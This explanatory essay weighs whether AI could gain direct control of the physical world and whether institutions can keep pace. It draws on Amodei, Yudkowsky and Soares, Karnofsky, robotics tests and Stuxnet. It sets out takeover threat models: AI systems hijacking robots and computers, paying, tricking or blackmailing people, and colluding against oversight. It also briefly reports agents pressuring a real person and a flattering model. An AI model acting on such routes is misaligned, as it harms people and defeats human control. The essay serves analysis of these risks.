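# Whether Intelligence Could Come to Control the Physical World, and Whether Institutions and Values Can Keep Pace with Technology

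## The two claims and the argument that joins them

Many arguments about catastrophic risk from advanced technology rest on two claims. The first is that information technology, especially artificial intelligence (AI), will gain more and more direct control over the physical world, including laboratories, factories, vehicles, weapons and perhaps eventually matter at the smallest scales. The second is that people can reach this kind of power more easily than they can reach the social and moral maturity to use it well. These claims are separate, but writers often merge them, so that the danger seems to follow from a single picture of a species that gained power before it had the wisdom to use it. Evidence for the first claim has to come from physics, engineering and economics, and evidence for the second from history, law and the study of moral change.

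The best-known recent statement of the two claims is *The Adolescence of Technology*, an essay that Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, published in January 2026. Amodei expects humanity to receive enormous power soon, and he finds it "deeply unclear whether our social, political, and technological systems possess the maturity" to handle it. His company sells the technology he is warning about, and a writer for Quartz observed that the essay also serves as a positioning statement. That is a reason to check each part of his argument, since whether it holds doesn't depend on who makes it.

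### Amodei's version

Amodei uses "powerful AI" to mean a model, probably similar in form to today's large language models, that is smarter than a Nobel Prize winner in most relevant fields, from biology to engineering. It can use every interface available to a remote worker, so it can order materials, direct experiments and give people instructions. It can complete tasks that take hours, days or weeks on its own, asking for clarification as an employee would. It has no body, but it can operate existing tools, robots and laboratory equipment through a computer, and in theory it could design its own. The computers used to train it can run millions of copies, which work separately or together at roughly 10 to 100 times human speed. Amodei adds that the response time of the physical world may hold the copies back, which matters a good deal for the first claim.

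He sums this up as a "country of geniuses in a datacenter". He asks the reader to imagine being the national security adviser of a major state around 2027, when 50 million people appear somewhere in the world. Each is far more capable than any Nobel laureate or statesman and thinks ten times as fast as anyone else. The adviser would want to know what they want, and whether terrorists or a dictator could hire them. Even if they were peaceful, they could cause mass unemployment or change the world too quickly for anyone to cope.

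The numbers are rough. Amodei mentions a speed advantage of hundreds of times and then settles on ten times, and in a later essay, *Policy on the AI Exponential*, he puts the population at 100 million. The exact figures matter little compared with the word "country", because a country has ports, factories and many millions of people who can do physical work, whereas a datacentre has a power supply and a network connection.

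Amodei treats this lack of a body as the best objection to the idea that such a "country" could take over the world. He replies that AI systems could seize control of existing machines, such as self-driving cars, and could speed up robotics research or build a fleet of robots. He also doubts that a physical presence is necessary, since people already do a great deal on behalf of others they have never met. In a footnote, he adds that AI systems could manipulate or pay large numbers of people to act in the physical world.

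The footnote is probably the strongest part of the reply for the near term, because it requires no new machine. But it is in tension with what Amodei writes about dictatorship, where he treats the need for human helpers as a safeguard. Autocrats depend on people to carry out their orders, and people often have limits to how inhumane they will be. If soldiers can refuse a dictator, a courier or a laboratory technician can refuse a machine, or at least ask what the parcel is for. Helpers who don't know the purpose of the work will refuse less often, so the safeguard is imperfect. Still, people can interrupt power that depends on their help, so control can be more or less direct.

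Amodei took his title from the astronomer Carl Sagan. He opens with a scene from the film of Sagan's *Contact*, in which an astronomer says she would ask an alien civilisation how it survived its "technological adolescence". Sagan had already used the phrase in *The Quest for Extraterrestrial Intelligence*, a 1978 magazine article arguing that a single message from space would prove survival possible. The evidence cannot support the expectation of survival that the phrase implies. Teenagers normally grow up, but humanity, as Sagan conceded, has information about only one civilisation and none about its future.

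### Five terms

*Intelligence* is the ability to find actions that achieve goals across many kinds of problem. For example, a parent uses it to get three children to three schools on the morning of a bus strike. Something intelligent in this sense need not be conscious or have good goals.

An *actuator* is anything that turns a signal into a physical effect, such as the valve that lets gas into a boiler when the thermostat switches on. A person who follows instructions is also an actuator, so Amodei's footnote belongs to the argument about control over matter.

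An *institution* is a lasting set of rules together with the people and organisations that apply them. Driver licensing, for example, consists of a test, an office that issues licences and police who ask to see them. A *value* is a standard by which people judge what is right or worth doing, whether or not anybody enforces it. Someone who has had three drinks and leaves the car at the pub, even though no police are about, is acting on a value.

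*Maturity* is the ability of people and institutions to foresee, restrain and correct harmful uses of the power they hold. A town council shows maturity when it predicts that drivers will speed past a new school, sets a speed limit before the school opens, and moves the crossing after a near miss. Maturity requires more than good intentions, and it is always relative to a particular power, so a council that manages cars well may not know what to do about drones.

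Amodei does not define the word, but one of his examples shows why its parts need to be separated. When he wrote, no federal rule in the United States required companies that make DNA to order to screen orders for dangerous pathogens. He cites an MIT study in which 36 of 38 providers fulfilled an order containing the sequence of the 1918 influenza virus. Foresight was present, since researchers had seen the hazard clearly enough to test for it, but restraint was missing.

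### The argument in four premises

With these terms, the joined argument runs as follows.

1. Intelligence can obtain growing control over matter.
2. It may do so soon and fast.
3. Institutions and values adapt more slowly.
4. Great power without matching maturity makes catastrophe likely.

Therefore the transition to that power is dangerous.

Premise 1 is about what is possible. It holds only if intelligence can find workable designs and plans, and actuators can carry them out. Amodei defends the second condition in his reply to the objection about bodies.

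Premise 2 adds a date. Amodei supports it with scaling laws, the observation that AI systems improve predictably on measured cognitive skills as developers add computing power and training tasks. He also points to a feedback loop in which AI already writes much of the code at Anthropic, which speeds up work on the next generation of AI. In January he thought that one generation might be building the next by itself within one to two years. This evidence is about cognitive ability, and concluding that AI would also gain control of the physical world quickly requires a further step. Amodei partly concedes this when he says that many of the social consequences of powerful AI may arrive a few years after the technology.

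Amodei makes his fullest case for premise 3 in the policy essay. He compares political institutions to Treebeard, the walking tree in *The Lord of the Rings* who needs a whole day to greet another tree. In the several years that the US Congress can take to act, he writes, AI could go from an amusing toy to the full country of geniuses. He grants that legislatures are often slow for good reasons, because governments hold grave powers and should not use them hastily. Scholars have studied such delays for a century under names such as cultural lag and the pacing problem. Amodei's evidence is mostly about lawmakers, but the premise also covers values, which may change at a different speed. He notes that the American public worries about AI more than its policymakers do, which suggests that attitudes can change before the law does.

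Premise 4 joins the two claims. Amodei takes the mechanism behind it from *Why the Future Doesn't Need Us*, an essay the computer scientist Bill Joy wrote about 25 years earlier. Mass destruction requires both the ability and the motive. Few people today have both, because somebody with the skill to make and release a plague has usually trained for a long time and has a career to lose. An AI system that could walk an untrained person through the process would give people with the motive the ability too.

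The number of people with access strongly affects the risk of an attack. Suppose *n* people have the ability, and each has a small, independent chance *p* per year of using it successfully to kill on a large scale. The chance of at least one such attack in *t* years is 1 − (1 − *p*)^(*nt*). If *p* is one in ten million and *t* is five years, the chance is about 0.05 per cent with a thousand people and about 39 per cent with a million, although each person is no more dangerous. These inputs are invented, and the example is meant only to show how the risk grows with *n*. In this model, maturity is whatever lowers *n* (control of access) or *p* (screening, detection, deterrence, good upbringing).

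Amodei points out that seizing power works differently. A would-be dictator has to overcome everybody else, so the actors to watch are the few strongest, including governments and AI companies. A society that restrains millions of ordinary users well could still be unable to restrain its own army.

Amodei raises what he considers the best objection to the mechanism, which is that motive and ability might not combine. Most people who want to commit a massacre are unstable, while a biological attack takes months of patience and may infect the attacker. He calls this flimsy protection because motive and ability need to combine only once.

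The word "likely" in premise 4 is stronger than any claim he makes. He writes of serious risk, thinks humanity's odds are good if people act decisively, and rejects the view that first principles show AI systems will inevitably, or even probably, have harmful goals. The argument still works with weaker wording, because a transition is dangerous if the chance of catastrophe is large enough to justify efforts to reduce it.

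### How the premises come apart

None of the four premises implies another. A reader can accept that institutions are slow but deny that AI will gain much physical control, or the reverse, and each position leaves a different worry.

| AI gains wide physical control? | Institutions and values keep up? | Main worry |
|---|---|---|
| Yes | No | Physical power that nobody can restrain or correct in time |
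| No | No | Surveillance, propaganda and job losses under outdated law; useful inventions stuck in old procedures |
| Yes | Yes | Abuse by whoever directs the institutions; technical failures that good rules do not catch |
| No | Yes | The ordinary costs and mistakes of a new technology |

The outcome in the second row would still be serious. Amodei suggests that the US government could probably record every conversation held in public without violating the Constitution. Until now no agency could have sorted through so much talk, but AI could transcribe it and build a picture of each citizen's loyalties. This would require no robots, only microphones and a law written before anyone could analyse so many recordings. Slow institutions also do harm by delaying useful technology. Drug candidates typically spend seven to eight years in the American and European regulatory pipeline, and Amodei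 worries more that regulators will hold up the benefits of AI in areas such as medicine than that they will miss the risks.

In the third row, the efficiency of institutions may be the problem. An army of autonomous drones could be under firm, lawful command and still leave too few people able to refuse an order. Amodei describes this as too few "fingers on the button".

One can also accept premises 1 to 3 but reject premise 4, arguing that defences grow along with the power to attack. Amodei sees some hope of this in computer security but much less in biology, where a pathogen spreads by itself while vaccination and treatment must be organised.

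The premises are logically independent, but they affect one another in practice because slow institutions also slow machines down. A drug that an AI system designs in a week still takes years to go through trials. Evidence for premise 3 therefore counts to some extent against the speed in premise 2, at least where a regulator must approve a design before it is used. The delay gives little protection against people who ignore regulators.

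### "Could", "will" and "will before we are ready"

Much of the confusion in this debate comes from mixing up three statements of different strength. "AI could gain great physical power" says only that this is possible, so one sound route to that power is enough to establish it. "AI will gain great physical power" is a prediction, which also requires that people keep building AI and that nothing stops them. "AI will gain it before we are ready" also depends on when we become mature enough to handle that power. The fact that technology moves faster than law does not settle which happens first, because a slow institution that starts early can still be ready in time.

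In news coverage of the January essay, a possible date quickly became an expected one. Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) attributed to Amodei a "strong belief" that the country of geniuses will be a reality within a year or two. Amodei had written that powerful AI could be as little as one to two years away, but could also be considerably further out. He saw a "decent chance" that it would arrive by the earlier date and a very strong chance that it would arrive in the next few years.

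He was less guarded about whether anybody could prevent it. In January he called stopping the technology, or even slowing it substantially, "fundamentally untenable", because other companies or authoritarian states would carry on. He allowed only that democracies could slow down slightly if they denied advanced chips to their rivals. By September his position had changed, and in *We Must Pace the Frontier* Amodei (2026) called on AI companies to slow the improvement of their models so that work on preventing risks could catch up. According to The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder's 3 steps to pace AI development*, he thought that even an extra year or two could greatly reduce the danger. He also warned that within six to twelve months misaligned AI agents might be able to build lasting networks of hijacked computers and do hundreds of billions of dollars of damage. Both time spans belong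 to the third statement, since the warning is about when the power arrives and the extra year or two is time for readiness to catch up.

In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, the political scientist Karpf (2026) disputes the second statement, though his objection does not affect the possibility claim. He argues that nothing about the future of AI is inevitable, because regulation rewards some uses of a technology and punishes others, and that the present race between companies results from leaving them unrestricted. He also doubts that we should trust the industry to set its own pace, and points out that Anthropic is preparing to sell shares to the public while it leads the race.

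Alberto recounts in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test* that the heads of OpenAI, xAI and Google DeepMind backed the September proposal, but President Trump rejected a slowdown and China's *Global Times* newspaper called the plan an attempt to hold back Chinese AI. A government may see the danger and still refuse to slow down because it fears a rival more. In that case, better foresight alone would not produce restraint.

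In November, Amodei (2026) argued in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that building AI is not like rolling dice with a fixed probability of disaster, because the size of the risk depends on what developers and the societies that govern them choose to do. This is compatible with his opinion in January that somebody was bound to build powerful AI sooner or later, since an inevitable technology can still have avoidable harms. But it means that the third statement, which predicts that the power will come before people are ready, is partly a prediction of how people will respond to such forecasts.

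## What direct control of matter would mean, and what AI does today

*Direct control* means control of physical events with few or no human decisions between a system's choice and the effect. An AI system would have more direct control when opening a valve than when paying a courier, because the courier could refuse. Directness is a matter of degree, and people who disagree about whether AI will control the physical world may have different degrees in mind.

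### Five degrees

The table sorts the degrees by what stands between the decision and the effect.

| Degree | Between decision and effect | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Control through people | Somebody whom the system persuades, pays or instructs | A chatbot talks a user into moving a parcel |
| Control through networked machines | A machine that people built and connected, and that carries out single commands | A program unlocks a door or turns up a furnace |
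| End-to-end control | Robots, vehicles or laboratory equipment that software runs from the goal to the finished result | A driverless taxi |
| Self-reproducing machinery | Machines that also make and repair further machines, starting from raw materials | None exists |
| Matter on command | Equipment that turns a description into almost any physical object | None exists |

Further down the table, people first stop making the decisions and then stop doing the work. A person who carries out instructions can refuse any of them. Nobody approves each turn of a driverless taxi, but mechanics still repair it and a city can withdraw its licence. Only self-reproducing machinery would end the dependence on human labour.

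A system doesn't have to move through these degrees in order, and it can mix them. For example, a driverless car that stops and requests advice from a remote employee depends on a person again for a few seconds.

Alt, Burns-Mill and Nelson, who are launching a robot-safety research group called Convergent Robotics, define physical AI to exclude systems that act through people. That definition suits research on robots, but in a study of control it would leave out acting through people, the one route to control that needs no new machine.

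### Mind over matter

"Direct control of matter" might also suggest a mind that moves things with no mechanism, as when a stage psychic claims to bend a spoon by thought. Known physics does not support this reading. Of the four known fundamental forces, the strong and weak nuclear forces barely reach beyond the atomic nucleus, and gravity does not depend on what anyone thinks. That leaves electromagnetism, but the magnetic field that a brain produces just outside the skull is hundreds of millions of times weaker than the Earth's. An undiscovered force might exist, but if it were strong enough to bend a spoon, precise experiments on ordinary matter should have found it by now.

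Moving matter also takes energy. Lifting a one-kilogram bag of sugar by one metre takes about 10 joules, and a thought or a computation can direct that energy only if something physical connects it to an energy store, such as a nerve to a muscle or a wire to a motor. A tiny signal can still have a large effect. A thermostat uses a very small current to switch on a boiler, but the boiler's heat comes from burning gas.

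On nearly every interpretation of quantum mechanics, observing a particle just means that an instrument interacts with it, and a detector in an empty room can do this. So the fact that observation changes a particle doesn't show that a mind can control matter directly. Greater intelligence might find a better actuator, or a shorter path to one, but it would still need one.

### Hard cases

A thermostat that lights a boiler when the room falls to 18 degrees has completely direct control, because nobody decides anything between the signal and the flame. Somebody chose the 18 degrees, but the definition counts only decisions made after the system's signal. The thermostat controls almost nothing and isn't intelligent, so a system can have direct control without much power or intelligence.

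A general, by contrast, can order a city destroyed without ever firing a weapon, but the order passes through officers, pilots and mechanics, any of whom might refuse. An AI system could therefore become very dangerous while its control was still indirect.

Stuxnet, a malicious program that security researchers discovered in 2010, is harder to classify. It had already damaged centrifuges at Iran's uranium enrichment plant at Natanz by changing their speed while the operators' screens showed normal readings. Outside analysts estimate that it put about 1,000 centrifuges out of action. Journalists have attributed it to the United States and Israel, but neither country has officially admitted responsibility.

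Nobody approved each change of speed while Stuxnet was doing its damage, so the last part of the operation was direct. But people had chosen the target, studied the plant, written and tested the program, and got it onto computers that had no internet connection. Whether Stuxnet counts as direct control depends on whether one includes those earlier steps. To judge any claim that AI did something physical, one likewise has to ask which part of the work the AI did and which part people did.

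The operators at Natanz could have stopped the centrifuges at any time, but nothing on their screens gave them a reason to. A human decision is a safeguard only if the person has accurate information and enough time to use it.

Finally, a factory that built whatever design arrived by email would give anyone with the address direct control over what it made, whether or not they were clever. That control would be direct because of how the owner had set up the factory, and the owner could make it less direct by hiring someone to read the orders. Most of the DNA companies in the MIT study were not far from being a factory that builds whatever it is sent. The sender would still control only the product, and couldn't fix a missing steel delivery or a failed bearing by sending another email.

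### The "no body" objection

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares argue in their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* that superhuman AI would kill everybody. One objection is that an AI system is software in a datacentre, so it cannot do much harm unless people choose to act on its output. On the If Anyone Builds It page *How will AIs be able to affect us if they're digital?*, they reply that an AI with internet access can do anything a remote worker or hacker could do from a computer. They say it could get help by paying, blackmailing, tricking or just asking people. It could also take over robots, which they think are now limited more by their software than by their hardware, and companies might hand over fleets of robots voluntarily. They think a superintelligence might need only a couple of assistants with access to a biology laboratory.

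The examples are weaker than the conclusion. One is crime bosses who ran their empires from prison, but they had already built organisations whose members had reason to fear them. Another is the hundreds of people who turned up for a Halloween parade that existed only in a language model's text. This is good evidence that false information can draw a crowd, but going to a parade is free and most people enjoy it, so the example is little evidence of whether people would make a sacrifice or do something frightening.

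Yudkowsky and Soares's example of GPT-4o is better. OpenAI withdrew this model, partly in favour of one that flattered users less. So many users demanded it back that some of the company's researchers were surprised, and OpenAI soon restored it for paying customers. Yudkowsky and Soares point out that the model had not even been trying to recruit supporters.

*AI Could Defeat All Of Us Combined*, a post on Holden Karnofsky's blog Cold Takes, makes the argument without assuming superhuman intelligence. Karnofsky supposes that around 2036 a company builds a system that can do roughly what a person working remotely can do. Training such a system takes far more computing power than running it. By his estimate, the computers that trained it could run several hundred million copies for about a year each, equal to 5 to 10 per cent of the world's working-age population. The copies could earn money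 and rent more computers. He asks the reader to imagine a huge and growing population of skilled people on another planet, trying to bring down civilisation using only the internet. He argues that if we would worry about them, we should also worry about AI systems without bodies.

Karnofsky sets aside whether AI systems would attack, and asks whether they could win if they did so together. On that assumption, his comparison with another planet seems to answer the simplest form of the objection, since something can have physical effects without having a body. But a remote worker depends on people at the other end to accept the payment, trust the message and unpack the delivery. If everyone knew the planet was hostile, we would presumably cut the connection. Its inhabitants would do better if we didn't know, or if we had come to rely on their work.

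### Refusal, failure and disconnection

*The Case for AI Doom Rests on Three Unsettled Questions* (Kraus, 2025), a review of Yudkowsky and Soares's book, argues that intelligence is not the same as power. In the book's story, an AI called Sable overcomes one obstacle after another, and Kraus observes that people could stop it at each one. AI companies could make their models harder to steal, and biology laboratories could tighten their security. Cheap language models could check the outputs and emails of more capable ones for signs of malice. New inventions would still require experiments, which an AI's simulations might not speed up as much as the story needs. Billions of people, and perhaps billions of other AI agents, would also have reasons to prevent any one system from taking over.

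Yudkowsky and Soares reply to the last point that nobody would know how to keep those other agents on humanity's side, so the agents might collude against us. Kraus thinks that aligning them (giving them the goals their developers intend) may be easier than the book claims, and that alignment doesn't have to be perfect to prevent widespread collusion. This dispute is unsettled, but it is about the goals of AI systems, so whether they have bodies makes no difference to it.

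The disagreement about routes is partly about how reliable the individual steps are, because having many routes helps a great deal if the steps are reliable and rather little otherwise. Suppose a route has ten steps and each works with probability *r*, so the whole route works with probability *r*^10. If a system has five independent routes, the chance that at least one works is 1 − (1 − *r*^10)^5, which is about 88 per cent if *r* is 0.9 but only 13 per cent if *r* is 0.7. These numbers are invented, and the formula is wrong in two ways. A system that can retry a failed step unnoticed will do better, but routes that rely on the same electricity supply or the same secret will tend to fail together, so five may be worth little more than one.

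Supply chains are probably the strongest part of the reply at present. Datacentres need electricity, cooling and new chips, and people operate the power stations and factories that supply them. A system that turned those people against it before machines could do their jobs would soon struggle to keep running.

But people who can cut off an AI system may not be willing to. Karnofsky expects companies to build AI into the whole economy because it is profitable, after which disconnecting it would be very expensive. Alt and colleagues add that robots are harder to switch off than chatbots. To shut down a fleet, people might have to visit many warehouses, hospitals and homes. A permanent network connection would make this easier, but it would also give attackers a way in. Alt and colleagues also point out that warehouses and ports have already redesigned their spaces around machines, which makes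 it difficult to go back to human workers.

How far AI systems can get along these routes today depends on their reliability, and for several of the routes there are now measurements.

### Working through people

AI systems already often affect the physical world through people, such as when someone cooks a recipe from a chatbot. A continuing job is a more demanding test. In 2025, Anthropic and the testing company Andon Labs had Anthropic's model Claude run a small shop in Anthropic's office. Claude made the business decisions and people did the physical work. The shop lost money. Everyone involved knew about the experiment and was willing to help, so it could not show how often people would refuse.

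In August 2026 the UK's AI Security Institute reported that agents in its tests had put pressure on a real person online.

### Operating other people's machines

The most informative evidence about networked machines comes from tests in which a general language model, with no special training in robotics, has to operate existing hardware. AI companies or their partners ran most of these tests, so the testers know the models well but have an interest in the results.

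Anthropic's *Project Fetch* (2025) describes an August 2025 trial in which eight employees, none of them robotics experts, were randomly split into a team with Claude and a team without it. Both teams had to program a four-legged robot to fetch a beach ball. The Claude team completed seven of eight tasks and the other team completed six. On the tasks both completed, the Claude team took about half as long. Neither team got the robot to retrieve the ball autonomously. With only two teams and one day of testing, the size of the advantage is very uncertain. The participants also used Claude every day at work, so the team without it may have struggled more than people who weren't used to having it.

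A machine without judgement will carry out a mistaken command, as one mishap showed. The Claude team told its robot to walk at one metre per second for five seconds, although the other team's table was less than five metres away. The robot headed for the table until the organiser grabbed it and switched it off.

Less than a year later, in the second phase of *Project Fetch*, Ilie, Freeman and Troy (2026) gave the programming tasks to a newer model, Claude Opus 4.7, without a human team. Over three trials, it took an average of 9 minutes 35 seconds to finish the four tasks that both teams had completed. The team with Claude had taken 181 minutes, and the team without it 361. The model available during the first phase could not connect to the robot on its own.

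This is a large improvement in getting unfamiliar hardware to work, a step that has always limited what software can do in the physical world. But a researcher still plugged in the laptop and approved the commands, and Opus 4.7 failed to bring back the ball. It could put the robot behind the ball but could not correct the push as the ball rolled off course, which people using a hand controller had learned to do after some practice.

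Anthropic's *Project Pilot* reports a similar pattern with a small drone. The task was to find a particular person in an office and follow them. Andon Labs divided the task into five parts and tested 15 models from three developers, mostly in simulation. Anthropic had no access to the test, which makes the result more independent than one from its own staff, although the two companies work together. On four parts, the best model, Claude Fable 5, matched or beat solutions that Andon Labs' staff had developed with AI coding agents. It failed the fifth, which was to build an accurate map from video. When Andon Labs used the real drone, errors in the map carried over into navigation, and Fable 5 flew the drone into a wall that it had mistaken for a doorway.

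The four successes are also weaker evidence than they seem, because they count the best of ten simulated runs. On average, Fable 5 matched Andon Labs' solutions on three parts, and average performance has lagged about six months behind the best runs. The test involved slow flight in one office, so it provides little evidence about performance in crowded streets.

In *Claude plays robotics*, Berman, Ilie and colleagues (2026) tested why models that can program a robot so quickly fail to push a ball. They varied how much of the movement the model had to handle itself. At one extreme, the model set the forces in each joint. At the other, it gave instructions such as "walk forward" to a pretrained policy, a separate neural network that converts commands into coordinated movement.

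When AI models directly controlled a simulated robot arm, they completed between 0 and 5.5 per cent of kitchen tasks such as putting a plate on a stove. No model got a simulated humanoid to stand up from the floor. The simulator made these tasks easier by pausing while the model worked out its next command. Controlling a legged robot in real time requires about 83 commands per second, but the models produced one every few seconds. When a pretrained policy handled balance, the best model scored 54 out of 100 on a set of navigation tasks.

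For now, a general model is more useful as a slow planner on top of a fast controller. But when a model supervised a policy for moving objects, the two together usually did worse than the policy alone, although the best models reduced performance only slightly and helped with tasks the policy could not do alone. A system that took over a robot could move it usefully mainly if someone had already trained a controller for that robot.

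The Hindustan Times' *Humanoid robots are coming* reports that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, which was not designed for robotics, can teach itself to paint the Golden Gate Bridge when someone connects it to a robot arm. The article doesn't say how many attempts this took or how many failed.

### Robots that do the whole job

That omission is common in robotics. Second Thoughts' *15 Reasons Robotics is Hard* warns that a video may show the one success in a hundred attempts, in a scene that avoids everything the robot cannot do. A demonstration shows that a robot can do a task, but an employer also needs to know how often it succeeds.

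*Where Autonomy Works*, a review by Rivière and Denain (2026) for the research organisation Epoch AI, sorts robot tasks into five stages, from early research to normal commercial use. Picking varied items in warehouses is in commercial use. Roboticists interviewed for the review put its reliability above 99 per cent, though this is their estimate, not a published measurement. Warehouse conditions also make the robots' work easier. Amazon's Vulcan arm works in an area without people and calls for help with items it cannot handle. Boston Dynamics' Stretch unloads boxes by itself after an employee moves it into position.

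Outside such settings, results worsen quickly. The company Figure showed an uncut, hour-long video of a humanoid robot sorting parcels, and claimed 95 per cent accuracy at about a quarter of human speed. Robots from Physical Intelligence, another company, averaged about 52 per cent on a set of difficult household tasks such as turning a key. Robotic assembly of IKEA furniture is still in early research. In the closest attempt, a robot positioned planks of one type and a person drove all the screws.

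A warehouse that handles 10,000 parcels a day would make 500 mistakes a day at 95 per cent accuracy, but only 10 at 99.9 per cent. The Hindustan Times article also points out that building a robot that does something once is much easier than building one that does it hundreds of times a day for years.

Academic tests are useful here because the testers are not selling robots. Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *VLA-REPLICA*, built a test bench for about $1,050 by putting a robot arm inside a photographer's light box. They recorded 50 human demonstrations of each of ten tasks, such as folding a towel or stacking blocks, used them to train seven robot policies, and ran each policy five times per task. The best one, Physical Intelligence's π0.5, succeeded 54 per cent of the time. When the researchers changed the colours, the objects or the number of repetitions on eight of the tasks, its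 success rate on those eight fell from 55 to 35 per cent.

The samples are small, so a measured 54 per cent over 50 runs is compatible with a true rate anywhere from about 40 to 68 per cent. The cheap arm probably also lowered the success rates. π0.5 folded towels of a new colour in four runs out of five, but it never succeeded when it had to press a button or lift a bowl a new number of times. None of the policies could keep track of how many times it had already done something, and some went on shaking the pepper when they should have put it down. Understanding AI similarly reports that robots struggle with tasks longer than a few minutes, partly because they retain so little of what they have already done.

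Scores also vary widely between tests. *StarVLA-α* (2026) reports that on 11 tasks from RoboChallenge, a shared platform that runs policies on real robots, π0.5 succeeded only 12.7 per cent of the time, while the paper's own model succeeded 33.6 per cent of the time. The shared platform makes the comparison fairer, but the figures still come from the winning model's developers. According to *Active Real-World Factor-Based Evaluation for Generalist Robot Policies* (2026), changing the camera's viewpoint or the starting positions usually disturbs such policies more than changing the lighting. A score from one laboratory may therefore not hold in another room. Progress in measuring this is slow because, as *X2Real* (2026) points out, robots and places to test them are limited.

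A study from Anthropic found that robots can already do about three-quarters of the physical tasks in American jobs. The apparent conflict with these results comes mostly from the study's broad meaning of "can", which includes tasks that robots could do only in places built for them. The study covered about 900 occupations and 19,000 tasks, and Dagens PS's *Robotar kan ta över fler arbetsuppgifter* notes that Claude helped to judge what robots can do. According to El Español's *El muro de los costes* (2026), 49.8 per cent of the physical tasks were possible only in such places, for example on an assembly line, and 26.3 per cent were out of reach altogether. Robots could do the remaining tasks, roughly a quarter, in less specialised settings. Anthropic found that robots were competitive on cost for just 0.3 per cent of physical tasks.

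Much of the success so far has depended on redesigning buildings to suit robots. Software can run a physical process very reliably in such a building, but usually not elsewhere. This seriously limits its control of the physical world, because a system still needs people to act outside those buildings.

### Laboratories and vehicles

Automated laboratories are among the places people have built for machines. In 2023, a team at Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory reported that its A-Lab, in which software chose recipes and robots mixed and heated powders, had made 41 of 58 target compounds in 17 days. Leeman and colleagues re-examined the data in *Challenges in High-Throughput Inorganic Materials Prediction and Autonomous Synthesis* (2024) and concluded that the laboratory had not discovered any new materials. The robots had carried out the physical steps, but the software was poor at identifying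 the products, many of which were probably known compounds that it had misidentified.

Language models have since taken over more of the planning. In February 2026 OpenAI and the biotechnology company Ginkgo Bioworks reported that GPT-5 had designed six rounds of experiments for Ginkgo's automated laboratory, using each round's results to plan the next. By the companies' own figures, after more than 36,000 reactions the cost of making a test protein was 40 per cent below the previous best. People still prepared the materials and loaded the machines, so GPT-5 directed the experiments from start to finish but did not run the whole laboratory.

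Driverless vehicles are the clearest case of end-to-end control in public, with a record that no robot hand comes close to matching. *Comparison of Waymo Rider-Only Crash Rates by Crash Type to Human Benchmarks at 56.7 Million Miles* (Kusano et al., 2025) found that Waymo's driverless taxis in four American cities had 92 per cent fewer crashes that injured pedestrians than expected from human drivers in the same areas. The researchers work for Waymo, but companies in the United States must report such crashes to the federal regulator, which gives outsiders a way to check.

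Part of the reason is that, as Alt and colleagues note, vehicle safety centres on avoiding collisions, while a robot that cooks or cares for people has to touch objects and people all day. Roads are also more orderly than most kitchens because they have lanes, signs and rules.

A process that seems fully automatic on an ordinary day can still depend on a few people, as even these taxis do. When a Waymo car's software can't interpret a situation confidently, it can send a request for advice to remote staff. During a power cut in San Francisco in December 2025, so many cars requested confirmation at dark traffic lights that the replies were delayed and some cars blocked the streets.

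### Machines that make machines

There is no evidence yet that machinery can reproduce itself without human labour, though there is evidence of some of the skills it would need. Alex Gajewski, co-founder of the robotics laboratory Pantograph, predicted in the Hindustan Times article that a robot will be able to assemble others like itself in less than two years. As of February 2026, however, no robot could put together a dressing table.

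If he is right, this would still be assembly rather than reproduction, because someone would have to supply the motors, batteries and chips, each of which depends on a long chain of mines, refineries and factories. A robot that assembles delivered kits could reduce the labour in one factory, but its supply of parts would be as easy to cut off as before. How quickly machines could take over the rest of the chain is a question about economic growth as much as robotics.

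Making any object on command is even further away. The nearest equivalents today are 3D printers and DNA synthesisers, which each make one family of products from materials already purified and delivered to them. Atomically precise manufacturing would build objects by placing atoms or molecules in chosen positions. It would be far more general, but nobody has built a machine that does it at a useful scale. The case for expecting one rests on arguments about what physics allows.

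## The argument from physics that whatever natural law permits can be built

The physicist David Deutsch made the most general version of the argument in his 2011 book *The Beginning of Infinity*. He argued that every physical transformation is either forbidden by the laws of nature or achievable given the right knowledge. For example, no knowledge would let anyone send a message faster than light, but people who know how can turn raw materials into a radio telescope.

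A newsletter post, *Travelling at the speed of light*, reproduces the passage in which Deutsch defends this dichotomy. It has three premises.

1. If no technology could ever achieve some transformation, whatever anybody knew, that would be a regularity in nature that people could test.
2. Every regularity in nature has an explanation.
3. The explanation would itself be a law of nature, or a consequence of one.

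Therefore the laws of nature forbid any transformation that is permanently out of reach.

The argument depends mostly on premise 2, which is a philosophical commitment rather than a finding of physics. Someone who thinks that some regularities have no explanation can reject it. Premise 3 is also incomplete, because what people can do depends on what the universe contains as well as on its laws. Perhaps nobody will ever build a solid gold sphere the size of a galaxy, because there isn't enough matter within reach. Deutsch can answer that his claim is about transformations "in a given time with given resources", and physics does forbid making a large sphere from too little matter. But to know what they can build, people also need to know which resources they will have.

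*David Deutsch Eats Rationalism*, a commentary on his ideas, suggests that the dichotomy may be a tautology, since "the right knowledge" might just mean whatever knowledge would work. The half about knowledge is close to being one, but Deutsch's claim that only natural law could be a permanent barrier is more substantial. The commentary adds that he claims success is possible, not guaranteed.

The dichotomy applies to protection as well as harm. If physics permits a vaccine against an engineered virus, that vaccine is achievable too, so the argument alone gives no reason for pessimism about powerful technology.

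### Universal constructors

Knowledge needs something to carry it out. *Constructor Theory* (Deutsch, 2012) defines a constructor as anything that can cause a physical transformation and remain able to cause it again. A catalyst is a constructor, and a car factory is approximately one. Random thermal motion could in principle assemble a car from its parts, but the parts would rust away long before that happened, so cars appear only where there are factories.

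Real constructors make mistakes and wear out. Deutsch therefore calls a task possible if the laws of nature set no limit, short of perfection, on how accurately a constructor could perform it or how well the constructor could retain the ability to do so. He conjectures that any orderly network of possible tasks is also possible, so a supply chain would be possible if each stage is. This is plausible because "possible" already means that someone could make each stage's error rate as low as they liked. But engineers at any given time have to work with the error rates they have, and the errors accumulate along the chain.

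A universal constructor would be a machine that could perform every possible task, given the right program. The idea comes from the mathematician John von Neumann, who asked in the late 1940s how a machine could build another as complicated as itself. He modeled it on Alan Turing's universal computer, which can compute anything that any computer can. Von Neumann's machine has three units and a tape. A constructing unit reads the tape and builds whatever the tape describes, a copying unit duplicates the tape without interpreting it, and a control unit runs the other two in turn. If the tape describes the three units themselves, the machine builds a second set and gives it a copy of the tape, so the new machine can reproduce too.

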